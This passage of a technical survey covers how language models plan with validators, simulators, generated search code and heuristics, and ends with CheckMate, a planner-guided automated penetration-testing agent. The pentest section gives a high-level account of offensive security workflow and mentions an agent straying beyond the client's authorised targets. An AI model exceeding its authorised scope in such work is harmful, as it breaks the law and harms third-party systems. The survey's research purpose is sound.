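More rounds may not help. If every attempt at every problem had the same chance p of being valid, the chance of at least one valid plan in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. GPT-4's first attempts with misleading names were valid 4.3% of the time, which would give about 48% after 15 attempts, but the loop reached only 10%. The chance of success must therefore differ from problem to problem, and for most of these problems it stayed close to zero even with VAL's error messages.

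Recent small models also benefit from the loop. *GAVEL* (2026) reports that on long tasks, the success rate of Qwen3-4B rose from 21.8% to 55.4% when a program returned the errors to it, and that of Qwen3-8B rose from 41.2% to 76.4%. The models used 3.4 and 2.7 calls per task, respectively. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the error messages from the effect of having more attempts.

A program can also repair the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues passed GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a faulty plan and fixes it step by step. On Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from an empty one. When the problems used misleading names, starting from GPT-4's plans no longer reduced the search. GAVEL combines the two methods by having a program repair the errors that follow from the rules of the actions and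 sending the model only those that remain. This cut Qwen3-4B's planning time from 27.6 to 15.0 seconds.

Kambhampati and colleagues propose the loop mainly for problems that are hard to express in PDDL, and accept that a planner is far more efficient wherever it can solve the problem. One of their tests used travel requests with fixed constraints, such as a budget, and common-sense ones, such as a variety of attractions. With GPT-3.5, the best prompting method had solved 0.7% of these requests. Adding critics and allowing up to ten rounds raised the success rate about sixfold, to roughly 4%.

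Language models wrote the code for several of the critics. This saves work, but a mistake in a critic has the same effect as a missing precondition in a domain model.

### Frontier models against planners

Some models now find PlanBench problems easy, as Gemini 3 Flash did in the tests by La Malfa and colleagues.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in total, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

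Each model received the PDDL files for the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. Corrêa and colleagues compared the models with LAMA and with two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain each system solved. The numbers in brackets are for the same tasks with every name replaced by a random string.

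| Domain | Task | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks of blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 (12) | 34 (31) |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 (33) | 44 (40) |
| Floortile | paint patterns on a floor | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 (3) | 25 (18) |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 (28) | 36 (35) |
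| Rovers | collect samples and images on a planet | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 (10) | 16 (15) |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked places | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 (7) | 15 (14) |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 (38) | 45 (44) |
| Transport | deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 (21) | 30 (34) |
| **Total** | | **204** | **227** | **234** | **205 (152)** | **245 (231)** |

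Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Earlier models solved far fewer. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Because each generation of models has improved so much, their results will go out of date faster than the planners' results.

Results varied widely between domains. Both models beat every planner on Childsnack and Spanner, which Corrêa and colleagues attribute to the repetitive action patterns in these domains. Much of a Childsnack plan consists of making and serving one sandwich after another. The planners were clearly better on Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, and all three planners solved every Miconic task.

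Someone who knew in advance which planner was best for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the choices would have raised the number to 282, so the models and the planners complement each other more than their totals suggest.

Replacing the names reduced performance much less than it had in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks and GPT-5 26% fewer, while GPT-4.1 solved none without the original names. A model might do well with random names because it recognises the domain from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues could check this for Gemini 3.1 Pro because its reasoning is visible. The model regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, for example by noticing a grid with objects to push. It never identified the other four domains, yet it solved 134 tasks there with random names and 141 with the original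 ones. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success.

Names still affect how well other models plan. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld while keeping the problems the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, so without a checker the additional failures would have looked like ordinary plans. Debnath and colleagues also found that a system that sends easy tasks to a model and hard ones to a planner needs data on that particular model's successes and failures, because a measure of how hard a task is for a planner isn't enough.

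The planners also used far less computing than the language models. A planner ran on one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker models in the test, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy, even where they solve more tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

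The conditions were stricter for the models in one respect, because they had only one attempt. VAL rejects invalid plans, so further attempts could only have raised their scores.

### Acting one step at a time in a simulator

In these tests, the model wrote a whole plan before it learned anything about the result. An agent could instead try out one action at a time and see what happens. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, built a simulator for this, called PyPDDLEngine. Through tool calls, the model can:

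- load a problem,
- look up the current state,
- list the actions that are possible in it,
- take an action,
- return to the start,
- review the actions so far,
- have the simulator check a complete plan.

They tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model chosen to limit cost, on 102 Blocksworld problems from planning competitions. They compared it with the same model writing complete plans. When a plan was invalid, the model started again with no information about the error. Each method had one run, with 180 seconds per problem.

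| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward with LAMA's search | 87 (85.3%) | none |
| Model acting step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Model writing complete plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |

Acting step by step solved three more problems but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. With one run per problem, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

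Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback the simulator gives. After each action, the simulator confirms that the action was possible and returns the new state, but the model has to judge for itself whether it is closer to the goal. A coding agent, by contrast, gets error messages and failed tests, which often show where the fault is. The model's judgement was clearly unreliable in six cases where it declared a problem unsolvable and stopped early. It had found valid plans for four of these problems when it wrote complete plans. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal to the feedback, which would test their explanation directly.

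The time limit may also have played a part. On one of the hardest problems, the step-by-step method took between 108 and 136 seconds to produce a plan of 186 actions. At that speed, a plan of 300 actions would take about three minutes, the entire time allowed, even without a mistake. On the problems numbered 80 to 90, where the planners' plans averaged more than 300 actions, the model solved 20% step by step and 50% with complete plans.

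The simulator let the model start again after a mistake. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter setting, in which an impossible action ends the attempt, as it might in a real system where the action is unsafe or illegal. They used four language models, 50 tasks and five domains, describing each task in English and checking the results against a hidden PDDL model. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the language model wrote a complete plan in advance, but no agent acting through tools solved more than 40%.

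An agent in this setting could read the task, write a complete plan and carry it out, so in principle it never has to do worse than a model planning in advance. It could also look up the current state before every action, but the agents rarely did this, and most of their failures came from actions whose preconditions didn't hold. Each action returned only a confirmation, whereas PyPDDLEngine returns the new state automatically. If the harness always showed the state or blocked impossible actions, the model wouldn't need to look up the state itself.

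### What a checker does and does not guarantee

A system that returns only plans VAL has accepted never returns an invalid one, as long as the domain model is correct. The language model may still fail to find a plan, and running out of rounds doesn't show that the task has no solution. A complete planner does show this when it has no states left to search.

The models themselves rarely recognise that a task has no solution. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, they did so in fewer than 10% of attempts at ten unsolvable tasks. The early exits in the PyPDDLEngine test show the opposite mistake, treating solvable tasks as unsolvable. To recognise that a task has no solution, a model needs to know something about all the states that the actions can reach.

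*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presents evidence that this is a separate ability, using 1,040 questions from the ACPBench-Hard benchmark. Some questions are about a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what the state will be after an action. Others are about the whole space of states, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts must become true in every plan.

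Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with a statistical method from educational testing, which infers hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. The model that fitted best has two abilities, and the chance of a correct answer is the product of two terms:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties of the question on each, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the terms are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a language model is 2 points above the difficulty on the first and 2 points below on the second, its chance of answering correctly is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%. If the two abilities could offset each other, the chance would be 50%.

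They call the first ability, which covers single steps, operational reasoning, and the second, which covers the space of states, structural enumeration. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely changed structural enumeration. On questions about whether facts can ever become true, the largest Qwen3.5 model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, scored 57% with step-by-step reasoning. It scored 70% when the prompt contained a complete list of the reachable states, so part of the difficulty lay in producing that list. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35%, mostly because the program described the task incorrectly. Whenever the program got the list right, the model answered correctly.

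The same model correctly answered 93% of the questions about validating plans. This is far better than GPT-4 did when checking its own colourings, but a model that makes any mistakes can't replace VAL in a system that needs a guarantee. Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their results don't show whether larger commercial models have the same weakness.

VAL also doesn't require a plan to be short. It accepts GPT-4's six-step plan for the orange block just as it accepts the four-step one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, examined plan length with Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks whose shortest plan they could calculate. A task names some target blocks, each in a different tower, and the goal is to stack them. If d(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, and there are k targets, the shortest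 plan has

2 × Σ d(b) + 2 × (k − 1)

steps. Each covering block costs two steps to move to the table, and each target except the lowest costs two steps to stack. With three targets under 3, 0 and 5 blocks, the shortest plan has 16 + 4 = 20 steps.

LAMA failed or produced increasingly long plans beyond about 25 targets, while Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some tasks with more than 100. Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro produced a valid plan for about 58% of these tasks and a shortest one for 21%. These results are more mixed than their description of the model as following the optimum almost perfectly.

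When they put two targets in each tower, the share of valid plans stayed the same, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%, and the valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The model seems to have learned a rule of clearing each target and then stacking them, which gives the shortest plan only when the targets don't interfere with each other. Corrêa and colleagues saw something similar in the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often put all the blocks on the table and built the goal from scratch.

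Göbel and colleagues found that, on the 49 problems every method solved, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually wrote shorter plans than a version of LAMA that keeps improving its plan until time runs out. They think the model may be recalling solutions, because Blocksworld is so common in textbooks and online. Bohnet and colleagues tested this idea by rewriting their tasks as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or tables. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans for large tasks, although it began to fail at smaller sizes than with the original wording. This makes simple recall less likely, but the model could still be applying a general rule that it learned in training.

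Confirming that a plan is the shortest requires a proof that no shorter one exists. Some planners provide this proof by searching with an estimate that never exceeds the true distance to the goal. Bohnet and colleagues ran one of these planners on all their tasks with a 60-second limit, and it didn't finish any of them.

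## Using a language model once, to write the planner

A system that asks a language model for a plan must call it at least once for every problem. Katz and colleagues argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that developers should instead call the model while they build a solver for a whole family of problems, test the code it writes, and then run that code on each problem without calling the model again. The language model can write a PDDL domain model that a planner reuses across problems, parts of the search program in an ordinary programming language, or a program that solves the problems without searching.

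### The cost of calling the model during a search

Several systems from 2023 and 2024 use a language model inside a search. Tree of Thoughts, for example, asks the model which states could come next and how promising each one looks. These calls make the search slow, so developers limit how many states it explores, which makes it incomplete. The search is also unsound, because the model can propose a state that no action produces. Katz, Kokel and colleagues pointed out in *Thought of Search* (2024) that a program able to catch such states would have to contain the rules of the task, so it could generate the correct states itself. A language model is well suited to writing that program.

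As an illustration, suppose a search covers 100,000 states. One method calls a language model for each state, and each call costs 0.65 cents and takes 7 seconds, roughly as with GPT-4 models in 2024. The other method calls the model once to write the search code. That longer call costs 4 cents and takes 30 seconds, and the code processes 20,000 states per second.

| | One call per state | One call to write the code |
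|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 100,000 | 1 |
| Cost of the calls | $650 | $0.04 |
| Time for the calls, one after another | 8.1 days | 30 seconds |
| Time to run the code | none | 5 seconds |
| Cost of calls for the next problem of this size | $650 | $0 |

Cheaper models reduce both bills by the same factor, so the ratio stays at about 16,000 to 1. Making calls in parallel saves time but not money. Even if the model gets 99.9% of the states right, about 100 of the 100,000 are wrong, and any plan that passes through one of them may fail. Code can also be wrong, but a bug causes the same error every time, so it is easier to find and fix.

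Writing the planner often takes more than one call, because the first version of the code needs corrections. The comparison also doesn't apply to a model that writes a complete plan in one call, as recent models can for some large tasks. With such a model, writing a planner replaces one call per problem with a few calls per domain.

### Thought of Search

A search program needs a starting state and two functions. The successor function takes a state and returns every state that a single action can produce from it. The goal test takes a state and returns whether it satisfies the goal. A planner derives both from PDDL, whereas in Thought of Search, GPT-4 wrote them in Python from a description in words. For the delivery with two packages, they could look like this:

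```python
def successors(state, roads):
    truck, packages = state
    result = []
    for i, where in enumerate(packages):
        if where == truck:      # load
            result.append((truck, packages[:i] + ("truck",) + packages[i+1:]))
        if where == "truck":    # unload
            result.append((truck, packages[:i] + (truck,) + packages[i+1:]))
    for place in roads[truck]:  # drive
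        result.append((place, packages))
    return result

def is_goal(state):
    truck, packages = state
    return all(where == "shop" for where in packages)
```

A state contains the truck's location, followed by the location of each package. The starting state is `("depot", ("depot", "depot"))`.

Let R(s) be the set of states that the real actions can produce from state s. The successor function is sound if it returns only states in R(s), and complete if it returns all of them. A sound goal test never accepts a state that isn't a goal, and a complete one never rejects a state that is. Each of the four possible mistakes has a different cost:

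| Mistake | Example in the delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successor function adds a false state | It unloads a package at the shop while the truck is at the depot | The search can return a plan that fails |
| Successor function omits a real state | It never loads a second package while one is aboard | The plan is longer (here, two trips), or the search finds none |
| Goal test accepts a state that isn't a goal | It checks only the red package | The search stops too early |
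| Goal test rejects a goal | It also requires the truck to be back at the depot | The plan is longer, or the search finds none |

If both functions are sound and complete, a search such as breadth-first search is too. Breadth-first search also finds a shortest plan, because it tries all shorter plans before longer ones.

Katz and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of problem and repeated the process five times for each. A person read GPT-4's code and described any errors to the model, such as changing the original state instead of a copy.

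| Task | Problems | Average calls to GPT-4 | Time to solve all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 game: combine four numbers to make 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 1.9 to 6.8 seconds |
| Crosswords, 5 by 5 | 20 | 3.8 | 5.5 to 346 seconds |
| Blocksworld, 4 or 5 blocks | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6 to 9.7 seconds |
| PrOntoQA: questions in formal logic | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 to 2.5 seconds |

All five versions of the code gave the right answer to every problem, including one 24 game that has no solution. Tree of Thoughts had solved 75% of the 24 games in a sample of 100, with about 100 calls to the language model for each. The crossword comparison is less fair, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge, because their program received ten possible answers for each clue, including the correct one, whereas Tree of Thoughts had to generate its own answers.

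The running times vary because some versions were much less efficient than others. In Blocksworld, the fastest versions stored a state as a simple set of facts. Katz and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 at every step of the Blocksworld searches would have taken about 14 days and cost over $1,000.

These problems are small. A 24 game with four numbers has 4,573 states, counting each way of reaching a position separately. Counted the same way, a game with five numbers has about 274,000 and one with six has more than 24 million. Breadth-first search has no heuristic to guide it towards the goal, so it soon becomes impractical on larger problems.

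### Tests in place of a reviewer

The person who reviewed the code had to understand both the task and Python. AutoToS, the system that Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, presented in 2024, replaces the reviewer with tests that someone writes in advance. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes the successor function and the goal test.
2. A program runs the goal test on states with known answers. In the 24 game, the list [24] is a goal, but [24, 1] isn't, because the player must use every number.
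3. Breadth-first search solves a few example problems with extra checks. These catch a function that takes longer than a second or modifies the state it receives. An optional check, the partial soundness test, applies a simple rule that every correct step follows. In the 24 game, each step must reduce the list by exactly one number.
4. A program checks whether the successor function returns the known successors of a few states.

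When a test fails, the model receives the state and the incorrect result, explains the mistake and writes a new version of the function, which goes through the relevant tests again. The limit is ten calls per function.

Cao and colleagues tested five models on the four Thought of Search tasks and on Sokoban, with five runs each. GPT-4o's first attempts at the crossword code solved 40% of the puzzles on average. This rose to 60% after the code passed the third step and 100% after the fourth. With the partial soundness test, GPT-4o's final code solved every problem in four of the five tasks and an average of 93% in Sokoban. GPT-4o averaged 2.0 to 5.8 calls, depending on the task, and the smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 4.8 to 10.

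Cao and colleagues report 100% accuracy in nearly all cases, but this is the result of the best of five runs. A user needs some way to check the answers to know which run is best. Cao and colleagues checked answers with VAL for Blocksworld and Sokoban, which already had PDDL models, but a user who starts with only a description in words has no such model.

One error resembles the missing precondition in the ring example. In Blocksworld, three of the models wrote a successor function that let the arm take a block off a stack without checking that the arm was empty. If the arm was already holding a block, that block disappeared from the state, and the search returned invalid plans. The partial soundness test doesn't catch this mistake, because it checks that the number of top blocks equals the number of blocks on the table, and a held block is in neither group. Counting all the blocks would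 catch it. The feedback often led the models to correct the error anyway, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that code can pass every test and still be unsound or incomplete.

### Writing the heuristic

For larger problems, the search needs a heuristic. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa and colleagues had language models write only the heuristic, while a planner derived the successor function and goal test from a PDDL model. They used greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest heuristic estimate but keeps the other states so it can return to them.

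The prompt contained the domain model, two training problems, heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a list of common mistakes. Each model answered the same prompt 25 times per domain. A program ran every heuristic on 99 training problems and kept the one that solved the most. The models received no feedback. For Blocksworld, the heuristic chosen from DeepSeek R1's answers adds one for each misplaced block and two for each block on top of it.

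They then tested the chosen heuristics on 90 new problems in each of eight domains, with 30 minutes per problem. Many were far larger than the training problems, with up to 488 blocks compared with 29. The search ran in Pyperplan, a simple planner written in Python. The table compares DeepSeek R1's heuristics with FF, a widely used general-purpose heuristic, in the same planner. It also includes the additive heuristic, the best of six general-purpose ones in Fast Downward, which is written in C++, a much faster language.

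| Domain | FF, Python | Additive, C++ | DeepSeek R1, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 44 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 29 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 51 | 59 |
| **Total of 720** | **243** | **324** | **373** |

DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved the most problems even though they ran in a slower planner, and writing them cost about $6. Their lead over the additive heuristic comes entirely from Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport, and they solved fewer problems than it did in four of the other five domains. The comparison was with single heuristics, while a full planner such as LAMA combines several heuristics with other techniques. In a later study with the same test problems and time limit, LAMA solved 400 problems in these eight domains.

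In this kind of search, a bad heuristic only slows the planner down, unless it gives a solvable state an infinite estimate. The planner then discards that state and may lose the only solution. A planner can prevent this by replacing infinite estimates with a very large number.

### Finding the state where a heuristic fails

A bad heuristic does more damage with other search methods. Hill climbing moves to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate, keeps no other states to return to, and stops if no neighbour has a lower estimate. It uses very little memory, but a single misleading estimate can end the search without a solution.

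Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, tried to get language models to write heuristics with which hill climbing can't get stuck, whichever improving step it takes each time. They call such heuristics direct. A program checks this property on the training problems by following all the improving steps. When it finds a state with no better neighbour, it stops and sends the model that state and its neighbours, with the heuristic's estimate for each.

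The delivery example shows how such a process could work. Suppose the first heuristic counts the loads and unloads still to do. It starts at 4 and falls to 2 when both packages are in the truck. Driving to the shop leaves it at 2 and unloading at the depot raises it to 3, so hill climbing gets stuck. The model might respond by adding 1 whenever the truck is not at the shop. The estimate then starts at 5, and driving to the shop empty reduces it to 4. The only possible action there is to drive back, which raises it to 5, so this state is another counterexample. A third version, which counts the loads, unloads and drives still needed, passes because some action always reduces the total.

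With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the process needed an average of 3.4 versions per domain, compared with 25 for the earlier method. Eight of the ten domains needed at most five, while Sokoban needed nine on average and Floortile eight. Checking the heuristics took 10.75 minutes per domain, compared with 206 hours of processor time for the earlier method, partly because the time limit per training problem was 30 seconds instead of five minutes. A heuristic passes a problem if the program finds no counterexample within the limit, so passing does not prove that none exists.

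The final heuristics were direct on almost all the test problems that Pereira and colleagues tried, even though these were generally much larger than the training problems. With hill climbing, the final heuristics also solved more problems than those from the earlier method. This suggests that showing the model where its code failed works better than sampling many versions and keeping the best one.

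### Programs that solve a whole family of problems

Some problems don't need a search. For the delivery, a program can load every package at the depot, drive to the shop and unload them all, whether there are two packages or two thousand. Finding such programs is called generalized planning.

According to Katz and colleagues, Silver and colleagues (2024) had a language model write planners in two stages. The model first described the problem and a strategy in words, then turned the strategy into code. A program tested the code on other problems from the same domain and returned any errors to the model. The method worked very well in some domains but failed in others where the strategy was wrong, because correcting the code didn't fix the strategy.

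Stein and colleagues (2025) addressed this by having the model write the strategy as pseudocode, an outline that looks like a program. The model then works through the outline step by step on test problems to find and correct mistakes before writing any code. According to Katz and colleagues, this made the method much more reliable across planning competition domains.

Neither method guarantees a valid plan for a new problem. If the truck in the delivery could carry only one package, the recipe above would tell it to do something impossible. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) prevented this by restricting what the program can do. It receives the current state and a list of the actions whose preconditions hold, and picks one. If it picks an action that isn't on the list, the software substitutes a random one that is. The software returns a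 plan only when the program reaches the goal, so every plan it returns is valid under the domain model. The program may still repeat the same states and never reach the goal.

They had three language models each write ten such programs per domain and chose the best on ten small training problems. They did the same for heuristics. The test used 900 problems from ten domains, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. The last column of the table shows the result of choosing, for each domain, whichever did better in training, the program alone or a search that combines it with a heuristic.

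| Domain | LAMA | Program alone | Better method in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 61 | 90 | 90 |
| Childsnack | 35 | 11 | 19 |
| Ferry | 68 | 90 | 90 |
| Floortile | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 67 | 12 | 35 |
| Satellite | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Sokoban | 40 | 0 | 34 |
| Spanner | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Transport | 66 | 90 | 90 |
| **Total of 900** | **557** | **563** | **630** |

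The programs alone solved about as many problems in total as LAMA, but their results across domains were completely different. They solved every problem in six domains and very few in the other four. Using the programs in those six domains and LAMA in the rest would have solved 693 problems. Sokoban is a poor fit for this method because no simple strategy solves it efficiently, while the domains with perfect scores all seem to have one.

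The totals also leave out plan length. On several Transport problems, the program's plan was up to 100 times as costly as LAMA's. Chen and colleagues found that the program sometimes randomly picked unnecessary actions that undid earlier ones. Such a plan is valid, but a delivery company could not use it. The heuristic searches produced plans about as good as the planners', but solved only 397 problems.

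### The limits its advocates accept

Katz and colleagues write that these methods aren't ready for realistic settings. One reason is that someone has to decide what a state contains. In Thought of Search, people designed the state representation by hand, and AutoToS also assumes it is given. The choice is easy for a truck and two packages, but for an agent that navigates websites, it's unclear which of the many details on a page belong in the state. Language models have so far been poor at working this out.

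The heuristics and the general programs also start from PDDL, so someone must first write a correct domain model. Katz and colleagues expect that heuristics could be written from a description in words without much difficulty. They are less optimistic about writing general programs this way, which would raise the same questions about what to include in a state.

A third limit is that AutoToS, like the repair loops for PDDL, accepts each new version of the code without comparing it with the previous one. Katz and colleagues would prefer to search over many candidate versions, with the option of returning to an earlier one. Pereira and colleagues' process comes closer to this by showing the model all its previous heuristics and how each one failed, but it still develops only one candidate at a time.

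The language model also applies its judgement only once, when it writes the code. If the shop left a note for the driver, the delivery code would ignore it until a developer changed the code. Katz and colleagues think general programs are the most promising of these methods for agents, partly because a program can look up information while it runs. In AppWorld, a program could log in, read a list of friends that runs over several pages, and pay each of them. It could pass any subtask that needs a search to a planner.

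## CheckMate, a planner that directs a penetration-testing agent

The planners described so far start from a problem file that contains every relevant fact. CheckMate uses a planner for penetration testing, which consists largely of finding the facts. In a penetration test, specialists attack a computer system as an intruder would, so that its owner can fix the weak points. The test is legal because the owner has authorised it, and the permission covers only the systems the owner has named.

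Penetration tests need scarce experts. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, an April 2026 review of automated testing systems, Peng, Li and colleagues put the price of one thorough test at $2,500 to $50,000. Researchers first tried to automate the work with formal planning, and since 2023 they have used language models.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes CheckMate, which combines the two. A planner works out which actions are possible, a language model picks one, and an agent carries it out using instructions that developers wrote in advance. CheckMate was cheaper, faster and more consistent than the coding agent Claude Code working alone. It is less clear how much of this gain came from the planner and how much from the prewritten instructions.

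### What a coding agent did without a planner

Before building CheckMate, Wang and colleagues measured how far existing systems could get with almost no human help. They tested the systems on 120 containers, small packages that each run one vulnerable application, picked at random from the public collection Vulhub. They removed the names that would have let a system recognise the containers.

They tested four specialised systems and three general coding agents. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5 with no special preparation, got further than all the others. One of the specialised systems was PentestAgent, which some of the same researchers had presented a year earlier (Shen, Wang and colleagues, *PentestAgent*, 2024). It searches the internet for published ways to exploit a flaw, and it usually stalled when it had to make one work.

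Claude Code's success depended on both the agent and the model. Wang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 in a different agent and Claude Code with OpenAI's o4-mini, and neither combination confirmed an exploitable flaw in any container.

Even the best system had three weaknesses:

- It didn't keep to a plan. It would start on one approach, drop it halfway and turn to an unrelated one. In one session it scanned all of a machine's ports (the numbered channels through which a computer offers services), in another only the thousand most common, and in a third a list of its own.
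- It skipped steps and missed clues. For example, a pattern in a site's web addresses can reveal which software runs the site. An experienced tester would act on this at once, but the agent often overlooked it.
- It wrote its own scripts where well-tested security tools already existed. Wang and colleagues suspect that such tools are too rare in the training data.

A planner could help with the first two weaknesses, because it keeps an explicit record of the facts and what each one makes possible. For the third, developers can write the commands for the specialised tools themselves.

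### Planner, executor and perceptor

Wang and colleagues divide every system of this kind into three parts. The planner decides which actions are possible now and which is most valuable. The executor turns the chosen action into exact commands and runs them. The perceptor turns the output, such as logs, error messages and web pages, into a form the planner can use.

The division makes it easier to compare systems. ChainReactor, for example, used a classical planner to find ways for an ordinary user to gain administrator rights, but a person had to run the plan. PentestGPT used a language model to write the commands, which a person also had to run.

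| System | What picks the next step | What produces the command | What interprets the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainReactor | classical planner | developers in advance; a person runs it | rules and a language model |
| PentestGPT | language model with a tree of tasks | language model; a person runs it | language model |
| PentestAgent | language model with a list linking flaws to exploits | language-model agents using code they look up | language model |
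| CheckMate | language model, from a planner's list | language-model agent following a template | rules and a language model |

Formal planners had failed at penetration testing because they could not read messy output or write detailed commands. CheckMate uses a language model for both tasks. Developers still write the domain model, including its library of actions.

### One turn of the loop

CheckMate repeats the same cycle until it reaches the goal or has no actions left:

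1. The state contains what the tester knows, which at the start may be only a machine's address.
2. For each action in the library, the planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads to it from the current state. If there is one, it puts the first action of that sequence on a list.
3. A language model picks one action from the list.
4. The executor runs it.
5. If the action has effects known in advance, the software adds them to the state. Otherwise the perceptor reads the output and adds the facts it finds.

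Wang and colleagues also describe a shortcut that their pseudocode leaves out. At the start of each turn, the planner checks whether it can already reach the goal. If it can, the system runs the whole sequence of actions.

The simplified run below, with invented predicates, shows how the list grows. The goal is access to a server as an ordinary user.

| Turn | New fact at the start of the turn | Actions on the list | Model's choice |
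|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | address(server) | scan the server | scan the server |
| 2 | runs(server, app) | identify the version; run general checks | identify the version |
| 3 | version(app, 5) | run general checks; test the known flaw in version 5 | test the known flaw |
| End | access(server, user) | | |

The test for the known flaw has version(app, 5) as a precondition, so it cannot appear on the list until the system knows the version. A human tester follows the same rule from experience. The general checks stay on the list, so the system can return to them if the test fails. Claude Code had no such list and often lost track of the options it had passed over.

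### Templates for commands

Each action in the library comes with a template, a short prompt that names the tool, its options and the structure of the command. The planner uses the facts in the state to fill in the missing parameters, such as the machine's address or the name of a tool module. The language model therefore has no chance to invent a module.

The executor is still a language-model agent, which receives the completed template and runs the command. It can make a mistake in doing so, but this is less likely than when the model composes a long command from memory.

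Wang and colleagues present templates as an alternative to further training and retrieval, two common ways of teaching a model about unfamiliar tools. Further training is expensive. Retrieval searches a collection for documents worded like the request and adds them to the prompt, but the model must still work out the command from them. A template already contains the command, and its precondition determines when the tool is relevant.

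Templates could also help keep a test legal. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026) argues that the limits a client sets should be part of the code. If they exist only in a prompt, an agent that follows a link to another company's server may break the law before anyone notices. A planner could enforce a limit on targets by giving every action the precondition that its target is on the client's list. Wang and colleagues don't describe such a rule, and they ran their tests only in virtual environments where they had permission.

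### Effects that a model fills in afterwards

Classical planning requires a developer to specify each action's effects in advance. Nobody can do this for a scan, because its purpose is to find out what is there, so CheckMate lets the developer mark an action's effects as unknown until it runs.

Write s for the state, o for the output of the action and P(o) for the facts the perceptor extracts from that output. The new state is

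s′ = s ∪ P(o)

CheckMate has two perceptors that convert tool output into predicates. One is a simple program that handles results in a fixed format, which avoids the randomness of a language model. The other is a language model that handles free text.

This method loosens all three assumptions of classical planning. The starting state can be incomplete, actions can have uncertain results, and a scan can add objects that nobody knew about, such as a second service on the same machine. Wang and colleagues call the method "classical planning+" and describe it as the first classical planning framework in which a language model updates the planner's knowledge as it goes.

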